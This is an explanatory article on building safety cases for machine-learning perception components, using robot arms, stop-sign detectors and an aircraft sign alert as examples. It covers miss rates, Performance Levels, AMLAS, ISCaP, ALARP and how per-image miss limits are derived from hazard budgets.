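# Safety cases for machine-learning components: using measured failure rates to justify added safety measures

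## What a safety case is, and why learned components make it harder

A safety case, which some authors call an assurance case, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Developers write one to persuade someone who did not build the system, usually a certifier, a regulator or a customer. The method developed around conventional machinery and software. It is harder to apply when a machine-learning (ML) component performs a safety function, such as detecting people near a moving machine, because the component's behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

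Every safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) takes its definitions from an ISO standard. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, and it also limits how uncertain the property's value may be. The argument shows how the evidence relates to the claim and states the assumptions. Evidence can be a test result, a calculation, or the record of a review.

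A robot arm that shares a factory hall with workers must stop when a person comes near. The top claim in its safety case is that the arm will not strike anyone with force. This rests on smaller claims that the cameras and their software detect a person in time, that the controller then orders a stop, and that the arm halts before the person can reach it. The last claim relies on measured stopping times and an assumption about how fast people move. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) sets a walking-speed limit of 1.6 metres per second for an arm of this kind. If the arm needs half a second to halt, a person walking at that speed covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the system must detect them at least that far outside the arm's reach. If a worker runs, the assumption about speed is false and the argument fails, even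 if every measurement is correct.

### Hazards, misses and false alarms

The basic vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and safety is the absence of intolerable risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art, so a safety case argues that a system is "acceptably safe" rather than "safe".

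Stopping the arm when a person comes near is a safety function, meaning that its failure directly raises the risk of harm. Good practice is to design the hazard out first, for instance with a slower or weaker arm, then to add guards, protective devices and safety functions such as this one, and last to warn users about any remaining risk.

A safety case covers only the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The ODD that Kurzidem and colleagues use includes the lighting, the dust in the air, the temperature, the size and speed of human bodies, and the objects that may block a camera's view.

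A false negative, or miss, occurs when the detector fails to report a person who is there. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it reports a person where there is only a cart or a shadow. The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases in which a person was present. A case may be one person in a single image or a whole encounter with the machine, and developers may also count misses per hour of operation. These methods give very different figures for the same detector.

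For the robot arm, a miss is the dangerous error because the arm keeps moving. No stopping rule can react to a person the detector never reports; *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) makes this point about mobile robots. A false alarm mainly reduces production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a monitor stopped the robot when something entered an inner zone and cut its speed to 70% of normal when only an outer zone was occupied. Workers loading and unloading materials triggered the monitor repeatedly. A false alarm would cause the same delay when there was nobody to protect.

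False alarms can also cause harm. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may run into it, and a robot arm that keeps stopping gives workers a reason to disable the safeguard. A system can also achieve a low miss rate by raising many false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* discusses an earlier laboratory study that recorded no misses for its one participant, but false alarms in 65% of the frames. That study's stopping rule used the person's sideways position and ignored distance, which alone is enough to produce both a miss rate of zero and many needless stops.

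### How engineers treat hardware and software

Nobody can predict when a particular electronic or mechanical part will break, but failures across thousands of identical parts follow a stable pattern, so engineers describe them with probabilities. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), sets out the procedure for machine controls. The engineer finds the mean time before each part fails dangerously, preferably from the manufacturer's data sheet. If the failure rate is constant, it equals one divided by that mean time. A part with a mean time of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, has a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

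The engineer then accounts for the architecture. A second channel may stop the machine if the first fails, and self-tests may detect a failure before anybody needs the part. But dirt or overheating can disable both channels together. The calculation produces one number for the whole safety function.

Software does not break in this sense. A wrong instruction is wrong from the start and gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one deterministically linked to a cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can remove. Engineers do not normally quantify these failures. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, the successor to the DGUV handbook, explain that the published equations for failures per hour cover only random failures.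 No general model of systematic failures exists, and the design has to prevent them.

Developers of ordinary software rely on a rigorous process instead of a failure rate. They write a specification, derive the design from it, review the code, trace each requirement to the lines that fulfil it, and test the result against the specification. These steps become stricter the more the safety function has to reduce risk. The process is indirect evidence, since following it carefully does not prove that a program is free of faults. But engineers have long experience of which practices keep faults out.

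### Why a trained model fits neither treatment

Checking software requires a specification to check it against. For person detection, the requirement "report every person" is easy to write down, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a person. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful exactly where a formal specification is impossible, and give the example of defining a human. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.

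The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. When the model receives an input that isn't among them, developers have to assume that it will respond much as it does to similar training examples. That assumption is hard to justify for some algorithms.

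The errors are also repeatable. Kurzidem and colleagues list three situations in which commonly used person detectors may fail: an object such as a box hides part of the body, the person is in an unusual pose, or the clothing is unfamiliar, such as a fire protection suit. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses the worker once is likely to do so again. Training encourages this pattern because learning methods reach a low average error partly by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, as the National Academies report explains, and crouching workers are rare in most image collections.

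No one can trace a learned model's error to a line of code, because the model's behaviour lies in a large set of numerical weights, none of which has a meaning of its own. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The program contained no instruction about snow, so a reviewer who read every line would have found nothing wrong. Developers can retrain such a model on different pictures, but they cannot tell by inspecting it whether the error has gone or a new one has taken its place, so they have to test it.

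Three kinds of problem could keep the arm from stopping. The camera's sensor may burn out, which is a random hardware failure, and replacing the camera fixes it. A programmer may have written a loop that skips every second image, which is a programming fault, and correcting the line fixes it. Or the camera and the code may work as designed, but the model still classifies the floor as empty when a worker is crouching there. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a weakness in what the component can do. Because there is no broken part or faulty line to repair, the developers have to collect more data, add another sensor, restrict the ODD or find some other measure.

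A functional insufficiency looks like a systematic failure under the ISO/IEC definition, and Kurzidem and colleagues class it as one. Yet developers measure it as a rate, as engineers do for hardware failures. There is a reasonable case for this, because although the model may respond to a given image in a fixed way, chance partly determines which images the hall produces, so the share of people missed is a real quantity that a test can estimate. That share depends on the hall as much as on the model. The same detector, with the same weights, would have a different miss rate in a workshop where people kneel for most of the day. Heat and load also change a relay's failure rate, but engineers know those influences and can list them, whereas the list for a trained model is uncertain.

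### Performance Levels and the units of a target

ISO 13849-1, the most widely used standard for the safety functions of machinery, grades them on a scale of Performance Levels (PL) from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from the DGUV handbook, and the last column converts the upper limit into years of uninterrupted operation.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Mean time between failures at the upper limit |
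|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Robots that work alongside people commonly have to reach PL d. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) present a camera-based system that predicts where a worker will move. In simulated encounters, they bounded its rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for PL d. They describe meeting this bound as necessary but not sufficient. The standard also requires a suitable architecture, protection against common causes of failure, and measures against systematic and software faults, and their system has only a single channel.

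Failures per hour suit a function that has to act often. For one that acts at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, the general standard IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure per demand. A demand is one occasion on which the function has to act. For the robot arm, each person who enters the danger zone is a demand. That can happen many times in a shift, and Hauke and colleagues note that ISO 13849-1 deals only with functions in frequent or continuous use, so its targets are always hourly. (Older editions speak of the "probability" of a dangerous failure per hour and the current one of its "average frequency", a change of name that DGUV says has no technical effect.)

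A test on images measures the fraction of people in the images that the component misses, which is in neither unit. Converting that fraction to failures per hour requires other information, such as how often people approach the arm.

### The argument from a measured rate

Burton and Herd report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for complex learned functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Developers who try often start from a measured failure rate. They set a limit, test the component, find that it misses too often, and add safety measures until the limit appears to be met. Published patterns such as AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for ML components, divide the work more finely. For the robot arm the reasoning comes down to this:

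1. The target follows from the hazard. The highest miss rate that the developers allow is low enough, given how often people come near the arm and how badly it could injure them.
2. The test estimates the true rate. The share of persons missed in the test images is close to the share that the detector will miss in the hall.
3. The developers have located the shortfall. They know which situations produce the misses that put the component over its limit.
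4. The added measure lowers the rate by the amount that the developers claim for it.
5. The evidence survives the changes. Results from before the last retraining or the new camera still hold for the system that goes into service.
6. Therefore the risk is acceptable.

The conclusion depends on every premise before it. An error in a numerical premise directly affects the result. For example, if the developers claim that a second sensor catches nine tenths of the remaining misses but it catches only half, the true miss rate is five times the one in the safety case. It is harder to quantify whether the developers have found all the situations in which the detector fails. Good test results cannot show that they have if the test images lack the same situations as the training images.

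## How the argument for a learned component is built

The argument from a measured rate rests on the assumption that someone has turned the hazard into a requirement a model can meet, collected suitable images and tested the model fairly. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, requires developers to argue for each of these steps. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages, each with a set of activities, the documents these produce and an argument pattern.

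An argument pattern is part of a safety case with blanks for developers to fill in. The first pattern's central claim is that a component, whose name is left blank, "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard type of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims and finally into evidence, with context and assumptions noted at the side.

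### The six stages of AMLAS

The worked example is a camera-based stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In the scoping stage, developers describe the component, the vehicle and the environment, and list the safety requirements that the vehicle's hazard analysis assigns to the component. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. AMLAS takes these requirements as given, and its argument pattern includes the explicit assumption that the hazard analysis got them right.

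The second stage translates these into requirements on the trained model. Under AMLAS, the new requirements should include at least one for performance and one for robustness, which is the ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In the example, all three original requirements become a minimum score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines misses, false alarms and errors of position. The model must meet this minimum across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. The evidence that the translation is sound comes from expert review or from simulating a system that meets the new requirements.

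A detector can pass the translated requirement and still fail the original one. For example, a detector that finds 92% of stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of about 0.92, which passes. But it misses 8% of the signs, and the original requirement allows 5%. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that a threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and their own illustrative threshold of 0.90 would need that check.

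The data stage yields claims about four properties. The data must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between the classes of object, and complete in covering the conditions named in the robustness requirement. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the signs that British roads do not have. Completeness is harder to achieve because the six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations before the impossible ones are removed. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. They keep three separate data sets: one for developing the model, one for comparing candidates, and one for verifying the chosen model. People independent of the development team must collect and manage the verification set.

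The evidence for the model-learning stage is a log of design decisions, with the reason for each, and the results of internal tests. If several candidate models meet the requirements, the developers choose between them by weighing misses against false alarms.

In the verification stage, developers test the component on the independent data. These data should be deliberately difficult, for instance with partly hidden signs in fog and low light. A pass on such images is stronger evidence than a pass on easy ones, although the miss rate measured on them is not the rate to expect on the road. Developers can sometimes also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not alter the output, but these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

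In the last stage, deployment, developers list their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, test the component inside the real system, and plan how to monitor it. The stop-sign detector has to run on a small processor that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that processor.

Developers may have to return to earlier stages. If verification shows that the model fails in dense fog, for example, they may have to change the robustness requirement and collect more images. This can also happen after deployment. After hospitals began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, it emerged that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard nobody had identified at the design stage. The finding prompted a review of the hazard analysis, which is where AMLAS begins.

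Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It has been more useful for identifying safety claims than for setting the numbers in them, and a team can complete all six stages and still have to justify every threshold itself. Paterson and colleagues' list of open questions includes how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of the data from a safety perspective.

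### One branch for the robot arm

Applied to the robot arm, with invented figures, one branch of claims could run like this:

- The person detector meets its safety requirements in this factory hall.
  - The trained model meets the ML requirements that the developers derived from them.
    - The model reports at least 98% of the people within three metres of the arm, counted per image, even when an object hides up to half of the body.
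      - The model reached 98% on the test images. *Evidence: the test report.*
      - The test images are good enough to check this requirement for this hall. *Evidence: a count of the images by pose, clothing, lighting and hidden share of the body, and a review by someone who works there.*
      - The test equipment matches the equipment in the hall. *Evidence: a record of the camera, processor and software versions.*
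      - The testers worked independently of the developers. *Evidence: a record of who collected the images, and a check that none of them appears in the training data.*

Only the test report contains a measured rate. The other three items determine how well that rate supports the claim. If nobody in the test images wears a fire protection suit, the claim about the hall can be false even if the report is accurate. Parallel branches would cover false alarms, dust and poor light, and the training data.

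### How a weakness becomes a failure

AMLAS organises the claims but does not cover how a model comes to fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts an older engineering model in which faults lead to errors and errors lead to failures. In the version for learned components, a cause produces an insufficiency, the insufficiency produces an error when an input triggers it, and the error becomes a failure if nothing corrects it.

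Suppose the robot arm's model recognises crouching people poorly because few of its training images show them. The shortage of images is the cause, and the poor recognition is the insufficiency. The insufficiency does no harm until a worker crouches near the arm, which Burton calls a triggering condition. The model then makes an error by reporting an empty floor. If no later step in the software catches the error, the arm keeps moving.

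The cause can also be in the specification. For example, "Detect a pedestrian in the road" does not define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the pedestrian must be detected, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate. The cause can also be in the model and its training. For example, the developers may choose a type of model that cannot represent the task, or the model may fit some parts of the ODD too closely and others too loosely.

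Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories along this chain:

- direct measurements of how often the whole ML system fails;
- tests of particular weaknesses in the model, such as how its errors cluster;
- measures that catch errors during operation;
- measures at design time that make weaknesses less likely, such as better training data.

The measured failure rate λ is the share of tested inputs on which the system breaks its guarantee, counting only inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. The system is acceptable if 1 − λ reaches the acceptance criterion, AC. Burton does not expect direct measurement to be enough to show this, because a lower permitted rate requires a more precise estimate. Developers therefore also set two limits for each class of weakness: a minimum score in targeted tests, and a minimum diagnostic coverage, which is the share of the remaining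 errors that measures in operation must catch. If the evidence meets all these limits, the developers infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC. Burton describes this inference as a "leap of faith" that good evidence makes shorter.

The type of error affects whether developers can address it during operation or have to address it in design. Later software can examine a false alarm, checking whether the supposed person moved at a possible speed or appeared in one image and vanished in the next, but a miss produces no output to examine. Burton writes that for some errors of this kind, there may be no effective measure during operation, in which case developers have to address them in design. They may reasonably train the model to miss fewer people even if it produces more sporadic false alarms, because a filter can remove many of those.

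The word "may" is important because Burton's table of countermeasures includes some for misses in operation, such as comparison with data from other sensors. Countering a miss generally requires information from outside the detector's output, which a second sensor can supply if it does not fail on the same crouching worker.

### From a hazard to a limit per image

There can be a large gap between evidence about a model and a claim about the whole system. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an earlier template for self-driving cars. The template's sample claims are that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it has no steps connecting the two. Salay and colleagues propose their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception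 (ISCaP), to fill this gap.

The argument starts from the hazard analysis. For each driving situation in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, the developers work out which sequences of perception errors would produce that behaviour. A situation together with its dangerous sequences is called a "hazardous misperception pattern".

In the case study, a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-based detector that delivers ten frames a second. Salay and colleagues calculated that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, could cause a crash. The car's tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.

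Each pattern then contributes to the total probability of a crash as a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The sum over all the patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted situations, has to stay below the limit for the vehicle. In the case study, the last factor is cautiously set to 1, and the situation arises at every junction, once per 500 metres. Only the middle factor depends on the detector. The developers split it by how difficult the conditions make perception, in this case into ordinary and crowded scenes, and derive a limit on single-frame errors for each. Deriving these limits requires an assumption about whether one miss makes the next more likely.

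This layout shows where the risk comes from. Crowded scenes accounted for almost nine tenths of the upper limit on dangerous sequences, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in ordinary scenes. Only 67 test frames showed crowded scenes, so the allowance for statistical error was large. The easiest way to improve the safety case would have been to collect more crowded frames, without changing the detector.

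For the robot arm, the situation is a worker walking towards it. Suppose the camera covers the floor up to 2.4 metres beyond the arm's reach and takes ten images a second. At 1.6 metres per second, the worker takes one second to come within 0.8 metres of that reach, after which the arm cannot stop in time, so the detector has about ten chances to detect the worker. If a single detection stops the arm, only a miss in all ten images is dangerous. If the controller waits for three detections in a row to avoid false alarms, many more sequences are dangerous, and the detector needs a stricter limit on misses per image. A per-image limit copied from another machine could therefore be far too lax.

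ISCaP and AMLAS fit together fairly well. Under AMLAS, engineers must justify the step from a safety requirement to a score for the model themselves, and ISCaP supplies arithmetic for that step. ISCaP needs a separate argument for the quality of the test data, like the one AMLAS provides. ISCaP's weak point is the list of situations. For road traffic, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the missing 0.6% as a basis for the allowance. That works only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. Developers of a robot cell would need a comparable list of the ways people come near the arm.

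### Meeting a target and reducing the risk further

A component that meets its numerical target may still carry more risk than necessary. Developers can therefore argue both that the component meets the target, with a stated statistical confidence, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost more than its benefit justifies.

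Suppose the robot's detector is allowed to miss one person in 100 and misses one in 120, so it meets the target. If most of the misses happen in a dark corner and a cheap lamp would halve them, the risk is still not as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In another hall, the developers may have tried every affordable measure, but the detector still misses one person in 50. They have satisfied ALARP, but the robot is not safe enough to use. The safety case therefore needs both the numerical claim and the ALARP claim, because a system can satisfy either one without the other.

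The two claims also need different evidence. Only a test on fresh data can support the numerical claim, because the developers have already adjusted the model to the data they used to improve it. Records from training and error analysis support the ALARP claim, since they show which measures the team tried, what each one achieved and why the team stopped. Nobody can say in general how many training images are enough, so a practical rule is to continue until further effort brings little improvement. Both claims need an accurate description of the ODD and monitoring in service, which can reveal new options for improvement and conditions that the test did not cover.

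One objection to ALARP is that engineers do not yet know much about which measures for learned components work, or how well they work in combination. What is reasonably practicable also changes as the technology improves. The numerical claim is less vulnerable to these problems, but it depends entirely on the choice of the right target.

### Confidence in the argument

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd treat assurance uncertainty as a separate quantity from the failure rate. They define it as a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. Suppose two teams each report a miss rate of 1% from a test on 10,000 images, one using images from the hall where the robot will work and the other using street scenes. The first result deserves far more trust, even though the rates and margins of statistical error are equal.

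They grade it with a four-level hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Statistics can deal with the first two levels, which are chance itself and how strongly the data support a given probability. The third level is whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. The street-scene test does well on the first two levels and badly on the third. Both teams have a problem at the fourth, because neither can list all the ways a person in the hall might look.

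To find the doubts in a particular safety case, Burton and Herd go through its context, its evidence and its inferences, and ask at each point what remains uncertain and whether that matters. One of their examples is a runtime monitor for pedestrian recognition that flags inputs unlike the training data:

- *Context.* The monitor presupposes a definition of "unlike the training data", and nobody can give a precise one without first defining the normal inputs.
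- *Evidence.* Tests can measure how many unusual inputs the monitor catches. But such inputs are rare, and the testers have to choose or construct them.
- *Inference.* Even a perfect monitor makes the system safer only if unusual inputs cause the misses. If the model often misses people in ordinary scenes, the monitor will not help with those.

A team could therefore correctly report that its monitor catches 95% of unusual inputs without anyone knowing how much the monitor reduces the miss rate.

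Researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence value for a whole safety case, using Bayesian methods among others. Burton and Herd are cautious about this because the calculation needs a reliable value for each part of the argument, and those values are partly subjective. They place more emphasis on simplifying the problem. If developers cannot define a pedestrian, for example, they can require the system to detect every obstacle. The robot arm could likewise stop for anything above a certain size. That would remove one of the largest doubts in its safety case, but the arm would also stop whenever a cart passed.

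### Counter-claims

A more general objection to safety cases is that the teams writing them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. A GSN diagram has a place for evidence that supports a claim but no obvious place for evidence against it. These teams usually also want the product approved. They can therefore produce a well-organised document without trying to disprove its claims.

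Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that confirmation bias is a particular danger when engineers observe a failure, propose an explanation and judge whether their remedy will prevent a repeat, unless someone cross-checks the explanation. The robot's developers might notice that the detector misses crouching workers, assume that it saw too few of them in training, and add images. The misses fall, which seems to confirm the explanation. But if the new images were also brighter than the old ones, the real cause may have been poor light near the floor, in which case the misses will return on the night shift. Testing the detector on crouching workers in bright and dim light separately would have distinguished the two explanations.

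One reply to the objection is to write the doubts into the safety case as explicit counter-claims, which specialists call defeaters. Safety-case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021 for autonomous systems put the emphasis on finding them. For the branch of claims above, they might include:

- The test images show nobody in a fire protection suit.
- Workers in the test knew that the camera was watching and stood more upright than usual.
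- The same few workers appear in the training images and the test images.

The developers then have to respond to each counter-claim. They can produce evidence that it is false, change the system or its ODD so that it no longer matters, or leave it unrefuted and accept less confidence in the claim above it. A reviewer can see which they did. The second counter-claim, for example, would be hard to refute with the existing images, so the developers would probably have to record people during normal work.

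This helps only if the counter-claims are serious. A team that writes its own list may include mainly doubts it can already answer, so it seems better for outsiders to write at least part of the list. Some researchers have also begun using large language models to generate counter-claims.

### Recent safety cases, on rails and without a detector

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, most of them about AI, and sorted the arguments into six types. The robot arm examples in the last column are illustrations.

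| Type of argument | Why the system counts as safe | Example for the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Its safeguards together meet the criteria | The detector, the controller and the brakes each meet their requirements |
| Comparative | It is no worse than a reference system | It misses no more people than the laser scanner it replaces |
| Risk-based | Its estimated risk is below a threshold, or it follows a risk-management framework | Dangerous failures per hour stay within the range for PL d |
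| Causal | The developers found and removed the cause of a failure | New images cured the misses of crouching workers |
| Capability-oriented | It is unable to do serious harm | A limiter keeps the arm too slow to injure anyone |
| Normative | It complies with a recognised standard | The control system follows ISO 13849-1 |

The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues had to infer the type in some of the studies. The argument from a measured failure rate is mainly risk-based, but it includes a causal argument once the developers say they know why the component missed its limit.

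Safety cases now widely use the general form of claims, arguments and evidence, but their content is still uneven. The review repeatedly found the same gaps. Many comparative arguments use a baseline without saying whether it was ever shown to be safe. Many safety cases do not state how independent, complete or recent their evidence is. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring in operation.

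*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes the German project safe.trAIn, which works on driverless trains that must recognise obstacles on the track. The project bases its safety argument on development processes adapted to perception, unconventional forms of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. It considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate for the system.

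Thomas and Conrad do not expect a learned component to reach a high level of safety integrity on its own. Other parts of the system have to make up the difference, for example by checking the component's output with conventional software or comparing it with maps and satellite positioning. To make the component itself easier to assess, they suggest dividing the ODD into many small pieces, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. For the robot arm, one piece could be "one person standing in full light with nothing in front of them". A gap in the data would then show up as a piece without tests, provided someone had thought to define that piece. They also advise writing the safety case during development and using it to choose between designs, which is much cheaper than discovering at the end that the argument does not hold.

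All these methods presuppose a component whose output gives the locations of people or obstacles, which some newer driving systems may lack. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, for example, takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions with a commentary in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops two argument patterns for such models and applies them to one called SimLingo. One pattern supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the car, and the other supports the claim that it carries out safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes or overtaking.

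These claims are about what the vehicle does, so they are closer to the hazard than a percentage of images is. But the only perception claim is a broad goal that SimLingo processes the information from its camera properly, and without a list of detected objects, developers cannot calculate a false-negative rate. They could instead count how often the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The safety case for SimLingo applies to a driving simulator, where such trials are cheap and harmless, and a claim about real roads would need further evidence that the simulator is realistic enough. Burton's causal analysis also becomes harder. When the simulated car hits someone, developers cannot tell from the collision alone whether the model failed to register the pedestrian or registered the pedestrian and still produced the wrong manoeuvre, and the two faults need different remedies.

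## Setting the false-negative target from the hazard

Under AMLAS, developers have to justify their own thresholds, and the natural starting point is the rate of accidents or failures that people will tolerate. Engineers can divide that rate among the parts of the system to give the ML component its share. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the usual procedure. A structured hazard study identifies the ways the system can fail, and a fault tree links each of them to component failures. The engineers then work down the tree and give each component a maximum probability of failure. The tolerable rate at the top of the tree comes from the regulations of the country and industry.

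This procedure gives a probability for the component as a whole. The people who train a detector also need to know how often it is allowed to miss something in a single image, but few published examples derive that rate.

### From a failure condition to a limit per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a complete example at NASA's Ames Research Center. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network classifies each image, and a simple counting rule confirms or rejects the detection. Pai took the system and its failure budgets from a case study, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), and corrected parts of its fault tree.

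The derivation starts from a malfunction of the alert, which is the failure condition, the aviation term for a hazard at the level of the whole aircraft. Aviation guidance ties the permitted frequency of a failure condition to its severity. Dmitriev and colleagues rated this one "minor", which allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. The rating is lenient because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, with the system only as a backup. It would be harder to defend if pilots came to rely on the warnings.

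The fault tree then traces the malfunction to its possible causes, which include the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and the ML component. The ML component can fail by confirming a sign that isn't there or by not confirming one that is. The tree leaves out errors in conventional software, but Pai departs from normal practice by giving the ML component a probability of failure.

The budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. This division makes the result in effect a limit per sign, though Pai calls it a limit per flight or per taxi operation. The formula below also applies to one sign at a time.

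The next step is to calculate how many images the network gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. Reacting and braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time, and the counting rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. The component therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more images.

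If every image has the same probability p of a miss, and a miss in one image doesn't affect the next, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses. Pai finds that the result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, the break-even point. The network's miss probability must be at most 0.1 per image, which leaves some margin. The table shows the formula's results at these two values and at 0.2. The last column assumes one sign every two hours, as in the example.

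| Miss probability per image | Failures per sign | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.200 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore comfortably meet a limit of one failure in 5,000 signs. However, doubling p, the miss rate per image, from 0.1 to 0.2 makes failures almost 80 times as frequent. The ML component alone would then fail more often than the objective allows for the whole alert.

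The counting rule matters about as much as the network. With the same formula, requiring only five detections would allow a miss probability of about 0.17, and requiring seven would allow about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19, which they calculated with a different distribution. The binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the limit.

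A more permissive rule will also confirm more signs that don't exist. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a trade-off between the two kinds of error in laser-based car detectors. They set a limit on false detections and met it by discarding uncertain detections. When they applied thresholds chosen in one condition to another, such as rain, those that still met the limit also discarded most of the correct detections.

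### How many images the test needs

A measured rate of 0.1 is only an estimate of the true rate, so Pai also calculates how much test data the requirement calls for. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of samples, ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the probability of a larger error. Pai sets δ to 0.001, in line with the order of magnitude of the safety objective. For ε, Pai takes the gap between the break-even point and the requirement, 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024, and halves it as a safety margin. With ε = 0.012, the formula gives 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

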